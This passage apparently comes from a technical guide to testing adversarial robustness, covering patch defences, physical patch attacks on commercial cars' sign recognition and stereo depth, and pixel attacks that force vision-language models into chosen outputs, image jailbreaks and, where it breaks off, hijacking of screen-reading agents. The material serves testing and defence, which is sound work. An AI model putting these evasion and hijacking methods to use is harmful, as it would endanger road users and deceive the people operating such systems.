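Pintor and colleagues conclude that patches can make adversarially trained models misclassify images but can't make them output a chosen label. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because all these patches came from ordinary networks and even MobileNet, which has no defence, gave the target label only 1.7% of the time. A patch computed on the adversarially trained models might produce the target label much more often.

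A patch can lower accuracy just by covering the object that the model should recognise. To account for this, a tester should repeat the run with random patches of the same size and compare the results.

Pintor and colleagues present the dataset as a fast, approximate first check. If its patches lower accuracy much more than random patches do, the team has found a weakness with little computation. A small drop shows only that these ten old patches transfer badly, so the team still has to compute patches for its own model.

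### Finding and removing the patch

Many defences try to locate the patch, then blank it out or paint over it before the image reaches the model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes how several of them do this. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) searches for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi searches for regions with high entropy (unusually varied content). SAC and NAPGuard train a separate network to spot patches.

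Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven patch defences using 94 patches computed on eleven detectors. They measured average precision for people, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses someone or reports someone who isn't there. Without a defence, the score averaged 30.74.

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
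|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |

LGS is only five points behind NutNet on average but 26 points behind in its worst case. PAD does well but takes about 30 seconds per image, too long for live video. NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Testers should therefore score the detector's final answers rather than how well the defence outlines the patch.

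The patches in this table targeted the detectors, not the defences. When Zheng and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, the new patches could substantially bypass those defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, but such defences are also the easiest to test badly.

He and colleagues explain how earlier attackers defeated two older defences. The attackers got past LGS by including its smoothing step in the optimisation, so that the patch still worked after smoothing. They defeated digital watermarking, which masks the regions that most affect the prediction, with BPDA, which uses a smooth stand-in during backpropagation. When He and colleagues tested patches not adapted to the defence, a model protected by LGS kept 99.8% accuracy against an ordinary patch, so these tests alone would have made LGS seem secure.

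A defence can also learn to recognise one particular patch. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacked models that interpret infrared images, and its patch succeeded 94.33% of the time. Adversarial training cut this to 15.33%, but a patch optimised again for the retrained model succeeded 78.00% of the time. The advice against reusing saved adversarial images therefore applies to patches too.

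### Certified defence by double masking

A certified defence proves that no patch within stated limits can change the answer for a given image. Similar proofs exist for small changes to the whole image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier and covers parts of the image with blank masks large enough to hide the patch.

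The patch could be anywhere in the image, so the defence's masks have to cover every possible position. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a six-by-six grid of masks works with s = 33 and masks 64 pixels wide. Wherever the patch is, it then lies completely inside at least one of the 36 masks.

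The defence classifies an image as follows:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the 36 predicted labels.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second one.
4. If all these two-mask predictions agree with the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
5. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

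To certify a test image, the tester applies all 666 pairs of masks to the clean version, including each mask paired with itself. If the model labels the image correctly under every pair, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence give a wrong answer on that image.

The proof covers the three ways the defence can return a label. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The masked picture is then identical to the clean picture with the same mask, which the model labels correctly, so the 36 labels can't all agree on a wrong answer.

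A wrong minority label can't pass either, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, which breaks the agreement. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority. The mask that hides the patch then passes the check in line 4, because every second mask covers part of a clean picture, and the defence returns the correct label before it reaches line 5.

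Xiang and colleagues' defended vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while the undefended model reached 84.8%. They certified 62.1% of the images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence.

| Patch on ImageNet images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels (about 8%) | 46.1% |
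| 112 × 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |

An attack gives an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower limit. No patch of the assumed size can reduce accuracy below 62.1% on these images, so the tester doesn't need an adaptive attack to support that figure.

The defence requires a lot of computation. The strongest version took 672 milliseconds per image, and a faster one took 79 but certified only 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) reports that strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

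### What the certificate assumes

The defender has to choose the patch size in advance. Overestimating it hardly changes clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually, but underestimating it invalidates the proof, because a patch that no mask fully covers can still influence every prediction.

The protection a defense can certify also depends on the shape and number of patches. In tests on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against one square patch covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares. The last two results required larger sets of masks. With scattered patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture, He and colleagues cut the defended model's accuracy to about 10%, while ordinary patches of the same area left it at about 89%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers a single region that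 fits under one mask.

The certificate also depends on the model recognising partly covered objects. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign images with normally trained models. A single mask could hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and without the digits, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Retraining the models on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

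Their better model also kept 85.7% accuracy against real patches, but they computed those patches using the undefended model. On their 2,000 test images, the defended model's accuracy under the strongest possible patch of that size is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%.

Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set of clean images, but a deployed system receives images that may already be patched. The system could issue a certificate whenever all the two-mask predictions match the model's answer for the unmasked image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that if this rule certifies a clean image, it won't certify any patched version that the model misclassifies. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the model's wrong answer for the unmasked image.

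Their own method uses up to four masks at once and applies different checks to clean and patched inputs. With a 16-pixel patch, it certified 35.1% of patched ImageNet images, while PatchCURE certified none. The guarantee still holds only if every input is either clean or carries one patch of the expected size. He and colleagues violated this assumption with scattered patches covering 3% of an ImageNet picture, and PatchCleanser's check approved the wrong label for between 38% and 50% of them.

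## Testing patches on physical objects and whole systems

A patch that fools a model in a digital image may fail when it is printed and viewed through a camera, because the printer, lighting and lens all change the pixel values the model receives. Even if the printed patch still fools the model, it may not fool the whole system, since a car or security camera may combine many frames before it acts.

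### What a camera does to a patch

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next. Lighting then brightens, darkens or tints the printed colours.

A patch loses fine detail as the camera moves away, because each camera pixel covers a larger area of the patch and records its average colour. Suppose a patch is a checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) squares, and each square fills exactly one camera pixel. At twice the distance, each pixel covers two black squares and two white ones and records 0.5, so the whole patch turns grey. Squares four times as wide would still be two pixels across at that distance, and the pattern would remain visible. A slanted view squeezes the patch in one direction, which also removes detail, and motion during the exposure blurs it.

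Loss of detail seems to undo attacks more often than changes in brightness do. Kurakin and colleagues simulated both on adversarial images with a budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more of them, including as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

A physical test should vary these factors one at a time and record each setting.

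| Factor | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Several prints and more than one camera | Printer, material, camera and a photographed colour chart |
| Distance | Fixed steps across the system's working range | Distance, and the patch's width in camera pixels |
| Angle | Steps to each side, above and below | Horizontal and vertical angle |
| Lighting | Sun, shade, dusk and artificial light | Light-meter reading and time of day |
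| Motion | Several speeds, including the normal one | Speed, frame rate and exposure time |

The factors also interact. In dim light, for example, a camera needs a longer exposure, which increases motion blur. The tester should therefore finish by testing the combinations most likely to occur in use.

### Controls and repeated runs

Detectors also miss ordinary objects that are far away or badly lit, so a missed detection alone is weak evidence that the patch worked. As controls, the tester needs to film the same object with no patch and with a random patch like those used in digital tests.

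Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, build a test protocol around such controls. They show each patch on a flat screen in front of a life-size cardboard cut-out of a person, under controlled laboratory lighting. The screen lets them switch patches without reprinting or moving anything. They film from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down, and compare each patch with a black screen and with random noise. They take the detector's highest score in each frame and average it over the frames.

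Displaying a patch on a screen avoids a printer's colour errors, so a printed patch still needs its own test. Averaging scores over frames can also hide a high score in a single frame, and that one score may be enough to set off an alarm.

Repeated runs matter because a few results can easily mislead. In a test of three runs, a patch that works only 37% of the time would succeed every time in about one test out of 20, and a patch that works 63% of the time would fail every time just as often. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Bagley and colleagues complain that many studies present isolated successes, which conceal how limited the patches are.

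### Printed photographs, a turtle and stop signs

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test whether faint adversarial changes still fool a classifier when photographed. In 2016 they printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle. They cropped out each picture and gave it to the classifier. The next table shows their results at a budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack.

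| Attack | Accuracy on the digital attack images | Accuracy on photographs of them | Accuracy on photographs of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that stop working after the image is printed and photographed. The attack that was strongest on digital images was the weakest after printing, probably because iterative attacks rely on subtler changes. Both iterative methods had higher destruction rates on images chosen because the attack had fooled the model with high confidence, and the rate for the least-likely-class attack rose to 87.5%. Digital success rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing which attack to print.

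Athalye and colleagues took the camera into account, which none of these attacks had done, by using expectation over transformation. They simulated different views, lighting, camera noise and printing errors while computing the colours of a 3D object. For any one view, each image pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attack can pass the gradient from the image back to the surface. They computed the colours with projected gradient descent, printed two objects, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints.

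| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the 3D printing itself did not cause the errors.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt et al., 2018) describes an attack, RP2, that uses printed stickers or posters to make the detector YOLOv2 miss a real stop sign. RP2 uses the detector's gradients, which car manufacturers don't publish.

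### Published attacks on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and kept the exact models anonymous to protect the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one that recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

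Wang and colleagues chose RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, because these were the only sign-hiding attacks that had already worked physically on models other than the ones used to compute them. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. The rebuilt versions were about as strong as the originals or stronger. On the original papers' own models, RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

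Wang and colleagues could not access the cars' own models, so they used transfer attacks, computing each one on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

The researchers tested on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with light readings between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. In each run they drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it, which is when the driver needed each one. They ran every combination three times. They used ordinary signs as the control, and the cars displayed these in every run. The signs were temporary, so the cars could not have taken them from a map.

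The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, one with RP2 and one with SIB. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but every attack on that car's speed-limit function failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in the original FTE paper but failed on all four cars here.

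The overall rate gives every combination equal weight, so it doesn't describe the risk for any particular car. An attacker who could try all six patches on the vulnerable stop-sign function would probably find one that works. Wang and colleagues reported the results to the manufacturers.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

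### How a car remembers a sign

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after a one-second view and a 60-second gap. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

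Wang and colleagues call this behaviour spatial memorisation. The car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes, so one correct detection can be enough for it to remember the sign. An attack that hides a real sign therefore has to work at every moment of the approach when the car could register it, whereas faking a sign requires only one success.

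Suppose a patch never works in the first half of a car's approach and always works in the second half, so its average success rate is 50%. If the patch is meant to hide a sign, the attack always fails, because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it. If the patch is meant to fake a sign, the attack always succeeds, because the car detects the false sign in the second half.

### From single frames to the car's decision

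The rule that turns detections into a decision matters even when a patch works equally well the whole time a car is approaching. Suppose the car's camera captures 20 frames of a sign. One patch hides a real sign in 90% of frames, so the model still detects it in 10%. Another patch makes the model report a false sign in 10% of frames.

| The car responds to | Hiding patch succeeds | Faking patch succeeds |
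|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 12% | 88% |
| Two detections in a row | 84% | 16% |
| Three detections in a row | 98% | 2% |

With the first rule, the hiding patch has to work in all 20 frames, and the probability of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Requiring several detections in a row makes false signs much rarer but real signs much easier to hide. A tester who knows only the 90% figure can't tell whether the patch will nearly always work or usually fail.

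These figures are for frames that succeed or fail independently, but real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share almost the same angle, distance and light. In the extreme case where all 20 frames succeed or fail together, the hiding patch would work on 90% of approaches under any of the three rules. The tester should therefore record the sequence of successes and failures in each run and apply the car's actual rule to it.

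Wang and colleagues use a similar calculation to rescore attacks for cars with spatial memorisation. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ. With approach distance d, speed v and the shortest time t in which the car can register a sign, the two system-level rates are

hiding = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(d / nvt),

faking = 1 − [(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)]^(d / nvt).

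The car has d/(vt) chances to register the sign. The exponent spreads these evenly over the n measured stretches, and the formulas treat them as independent. If a patch works half the time and the car has five chances, hiding a sign succeeds only 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time because the patch must work at every chance, while faking one succeeds 96.9% of the time because a single success is enough.

The next table applies the hiding formula to white-box attacks on academic detectors, measured outdoors over the last 30 metres before a stop sign.

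| Hiding attack | Average per-frame success | Weakest 5-metre stretch | System-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the car would probably have detected the sign closer in. The system-level figures average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and over values of t, the time the car needs to register a sign, from 0.05 to 1 second. They use a range for t because the experiments showed only that one second was long enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second, but only 2% if t is half a second.

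SIB also has a version that fakes signs. The hiding version scored better per frame, but the faking version scored better at the system level. In the white-box test, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. On models the attack had not used, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the low overall success rate there is not evidence that the cars resist false signs.

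Spatial memorisation can't explain all the failures. One of the four cars never kept the sign in memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The patches may not have transferred to that car's model.

The low test speed may have made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. But motion blur might weaken a patch at higher speeds, and only a faster test could show which effect is larger.

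### Patches that survive a change of distance

Bagley and colleagues designed patches to keep their pattern as the camera moves further away. Their attack takes the loss that Thys and colleagues used to hide people from YOLOv2 and drops the penalty for unprintable colours. In every round of optimisation, it groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into blocks called superpixels and gives each block its average colour. Large blocks of one colour remain more visible at a distance than single-pixel detail.

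Bagley and colleagues hold the grouping of pixels into blocks fixed while they compute the gradient. This avoids differentiating the grouping step, which looks hard because a pixel either belongs to a block or doesn't. Each pixel then receives the average gradient of its block. If four pixels in a block have gradients of 4, 2, 0 and −2, each receives 1. The attack forms new groups in the next round, so the block boundaries can move as the colours change.

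On digital images, they measured the detector's average precision for people.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 92.23 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 24.97 |
| Ordinary patch, grouped after optimisation | 30.64 |
| Superpixel patch, first version | 22.23 |
| Superpixel patch, second version | 16.28 |

Grouping pixels into superpixels helped only when it was part of the optimisation. In the cut-out protocol, the superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than the older patch did at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the results varied widely between neighbouring distances. This is a good reason to test many distances, since testing only one could make the same patch look excellent or useless.

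In a less controlled test with real people, the patches usually failed when the person turned or moved sideways. Bagley and colleagues also tested the physical patches on detectors other than YOLOv2, but the results were "not good enough to be reported". This negative result is useful because the patches had looked promising in digital transfer tests, where the best superpixel patch cut the average precision of the small YOLOv5n detector to 27.47.

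### Stripes and stereo cameras

Many robots and some self-driving systems judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts from one to the other. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift.

Repeated patterns can mislead this calculation because several points look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the problem using a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when point x in the left picture resembles the point shifted by d in the right one. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n, so no single match is clearly best.

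Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about equally well, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it would cause trouble.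 Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. The team also developed defences, including a software change that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match.

Repetition alone doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* found that a plainly repeated patch at 7 metres was estimated to be at 7.1 metres, and it had to optimise the pattern's structure to get a real effect. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also tested its patches physically, using a ground robot that drove towards them and stopped 2 metres away, collecting about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The robot had no separate depth sensor, so the study used estimated distances as the correct answers. Measuring the true distance with a laser or a tape avoids this source of error.

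A wrong distance estimate matters most if the vehicle acts on it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole object with a computed texture and tested it on complete driving software. The software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

### A wrapped car, and attacks that need no gradients

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project drove a patterned car past a licence-plate camera and announced in August that the pattern had worked. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the video released later shows that the camera easily detected the plain car, often detected the patterned one, and missed it only in an impractical set-up. The demonstration therefore did not establish a reliable way to avoid detection.

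Swearingen used reinforcement learning to generate his patterns. According to TechSpot, his system tries a pattern on detection software, adjusts it if the software still recognises the object, and tries again. This requires the software's outputs but not its gradients. The Florida team's stripes and checkerboards don't require gradients either, whereas Bagley and colleagues computed their patches with gradients from YOLOv2. A physical test that includes only gradient-based patches could therefore miss a failure caused by something as ordinary as a striped fence.

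## Testing models that combine vision with language or action

A stop-sign detector has only a few possible outputs, so a tester can tell from the label whether an attack worked. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in free text. Similar models operate a computer from screenshots, or move a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. PGD and patches work on all of these with little change to the optimisation, but the tester needs a new loss and a new way to score the result.

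### The loss for a whole answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for an answer y₁ … y_T, given a picture x and a prompt p, as

L = −[log P(y₁ | x, p) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x, p) + … + log P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x, p)].

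The loss is cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens. If the three tokens of a correct answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. An untargeted attack changes the picture to raise the loss of a correct answer, while a targeted attack changes it to lower the loss of a sentence the tester has chosen. In both cases, the gradient passes back to the pixels through the language model and then the image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors.

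An attack that makes one correct answer unlikely may only push the model to another correct answer, such as "couch" instead of "sofa". Malik and colleagues tested attacks against one and several correct answers on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They used 500 images from VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with several human answers to each. LLaVA's accuracy was 75.5% on the clean images. With ε = 8/255, 100 steps of APGD against a single human answer cut this to 26.3%. A stronger version used several human answers, then attacked the images the model still got right again with more precise arithmetic, which reduced accuracy to zero.

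The right score depends on the task, and each kind has a weakness:

| What the test asks for | Usual score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | Match with human answers | Marks some correct wordings as wrong |
| One exact sentence | Whether the output contains it | Misses close paraphrases |
| A free description | Keywords, or a second model as judge | The judge's mistakes become part of the result |
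| A computer or robot task | Whether the task succeeded | Counts ordinary failures as attacks |

An attack is easiest to score when it aims to make the model output an exact sentence. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested six target sentences, with 25 photographs for each. With a perturbation limit of only 2/255, LLaVA produced the exact target all 150 times. The attack needed 10,000 steps per image. A 500-step version was much less successful, so a tester with limited computing power could easily have thought the model fairly resistant.

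### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

An attack on an image can follow the gradient in arbitrarily small steps, because raising a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51 still produces an image. Text has no such in-between values. The model replaces each token with a vector, and backpropagation gives a gradient for that vector, but almost none of the points along the gradient correspond to a token.

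Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (0, 1). A small step from "cat" towards "dog" gives (0.9, 0.1). The nearest token is still "cat", so the text doesn't change. The attack would have to jump to "dog", and the gradient at "cat" is a poor guide to the loss that far away. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but then has to run the model on each one to measure the actual loss.

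An attacker can also adjust far more values in an image than in text. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, whereas a 20-token sentence has 20. Malik and colleagues therefore consider images much easier to manipulate than text, and think that adding vision to a language model considerably enlarges its attack surface.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision under PGD

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They drew 500 questions at random from VQA v2 and ran untargeted white-box PGD on the photographs, leaving the questions unchanged. The number of steps ranged from 5 at the smallest perturbation budget to 30 at the largest.

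| Budget ε | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama, the less accurate model, was more robust. At the largest budget, Llama's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and LLaVA's by 36. At the small budgets that testers normally use, the comparison depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of starting accuracy. At ε = 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 points and LLaVA lost 8.4. Because Llama started with far fewer correct answers, its loss was 23% of its starting accuracy, compared with 10% for LLaVA. Llama also lost a larger share at 2/255 and 16/255.

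Llama's clean score is below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompt, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how Llama behaves when it is working properly.

The attack was probably weak, too. LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255, which is no limit at all, and accuracy well above zero without a budget is a standard sign of a failing attack. (Llama's rise from 33.0% to 37.4% between 8/255 and 128/255 is another bad sign, though with 500 questions it could be chance.) Other groups have attacked a smaller version of LLaVA on the same dataset with much greater success:

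| Test | LLaVA version | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, PGD | 13B | 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Malik and colleagues, APGD on one answer | 7B | 8/255 | 75.5% | 26.3% |
| Malik and colleagues, stronger version | 7B | 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, several attacks in sequence | 7B | 4/255 | 74.5% | 0% |

Model size or scoring may account for part of the difference. Fox and colleagues accepted any answer that contained a human answer, so "not red" would count as correct if the human answer was "red". Neither is likely to explain a gap between 79% and zero. The figures show that both models are vulnerable, but they are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy and a poor basis for ranking the two.

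### Defending the image encoder

LLaVA and many similar models use the same image encoder, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained only this encoder. For each picture x, their training minimises

max over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. A small value means that even the worst allowed change leaves the encoder's output close to the original output for the clean picture. The new encoder can therefore go straight into LLaVA without any retraining of the language model.

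LLaVA's clean accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 74.5% to 68.3%, while its accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 0% to 30.5%. None of the 150 targeted attacks succeeded at that budget. But when Malik and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255, targeted attacks on an encoder of this kind mostly succeeded again.

Malik and colleagues got better results from encoders trained on attacked images and their captions at a much larger scale. The next table shows average accuracy across four question-answering datasets.

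| Version of LLaVA | Clean accuracy | Strong attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Encoder retrained with the method of Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on attacked web images | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with the rest of LLaVA also trained on attacks | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The order of the repairs matters. Training the rest of LLaVA on attacks while keeping the original encoder reduced clean accuracy to 36.5% and left accuracy under the strong attack at zero.

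Adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it is a defence that takes much less computation. It raised the undefended model's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged its loss over noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues state that the gain does not hold against fully white-box adaptive attackers, so a tester shouldn't count it in a worst-case score. Warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be altered helped the undefended version only slightly.

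### The dispute over transfer

Outside testers of a closed model can't access its gradients, so they often have to rely on attacks transferred from open models. Research groups disagree about how well these attacks work.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They found that images optimised to defeat some models' safeguards seldom worked on others, unless the models were very similar. Serious efforts to achieve transfer mostly failed, but they do not claim that it is impossible.

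Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report far more transfer, but their attack has a different goal, which is to make a model describe one picture as another. They used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. They computed the changes on open image encoders and sent the altered pictures to closed commercial models. A judge model decided whether each description matched the target picture, and a second score measured how many human-chosen keywords the description contained.

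| Closed model | Success according to the judge | Half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The same answers from GPT-6.1 Sol can thus give a success rate of 61% or 16%. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. At a budget of 4/255, every transfer attack in the study was weak against the two GPT-6 models. Zhao and colleagues note that the companies update these models, so the rates may not hold for later versions.

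In earlier work, Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, another open model, and gave them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's captions normally scored 115.5 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. They scored 25.5 on the transferred images and 3.1 on images computed on LLaVA itself. The transferred images no longer worked when LLaVA used a retrained encoder.

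Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, try to explain the failures by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation. Suppose networks A and B both score how furry an animal looks, but A stores "fur" in its first internal slot and B in its second. A change to the photograph affects both scores equally, but adding 0.5 to the first slot raises only A's score. If B's representation is instead a random rotation of A's, with H dimensions, the same addition typically affects B's score about 1/√H as much as A's, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions.

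Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel changes made to attack one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others, while changes to inner layers mostly failed to transfer. They argue that a picture is like an internal change to a language model, because it arrives as vectors from an adapter, and that these vectors differed greatly between the models they compared.

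This can't be the whole explanation, since a picture is also an ordinary input and the misdescriptions do transfer. A plausible explanation is that separately trained models largely agree about what a picture shows but pass it to the language model in different forms. An attack that makes a dog resemble a boat needs only agreement about what the picture shows, while steering what the language model does next may also require the models to pass on the picture in a similar form. Nobody has yet tested this directly by running both kinds of attack with the same models, budget and optimiser.

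When testers attack a closed model with images made on substitute models, a success proves that the closed model is vulnerable, but a failure shows only that it resisted images made with those substitutes for that goal. It may still misdescribe other kinds of transferred images.

### Agents that use a computer

A computer-using agent takes a screenshot, writes a command, and gets a new screenshot after the command has run. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes this loop in three steps:

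1. The model M reads the patched screenshot, the user's task and the history, and writes an output yₜ.
2. A parser P turns the text into an action, aₜ = P(yₜ), such as a click.
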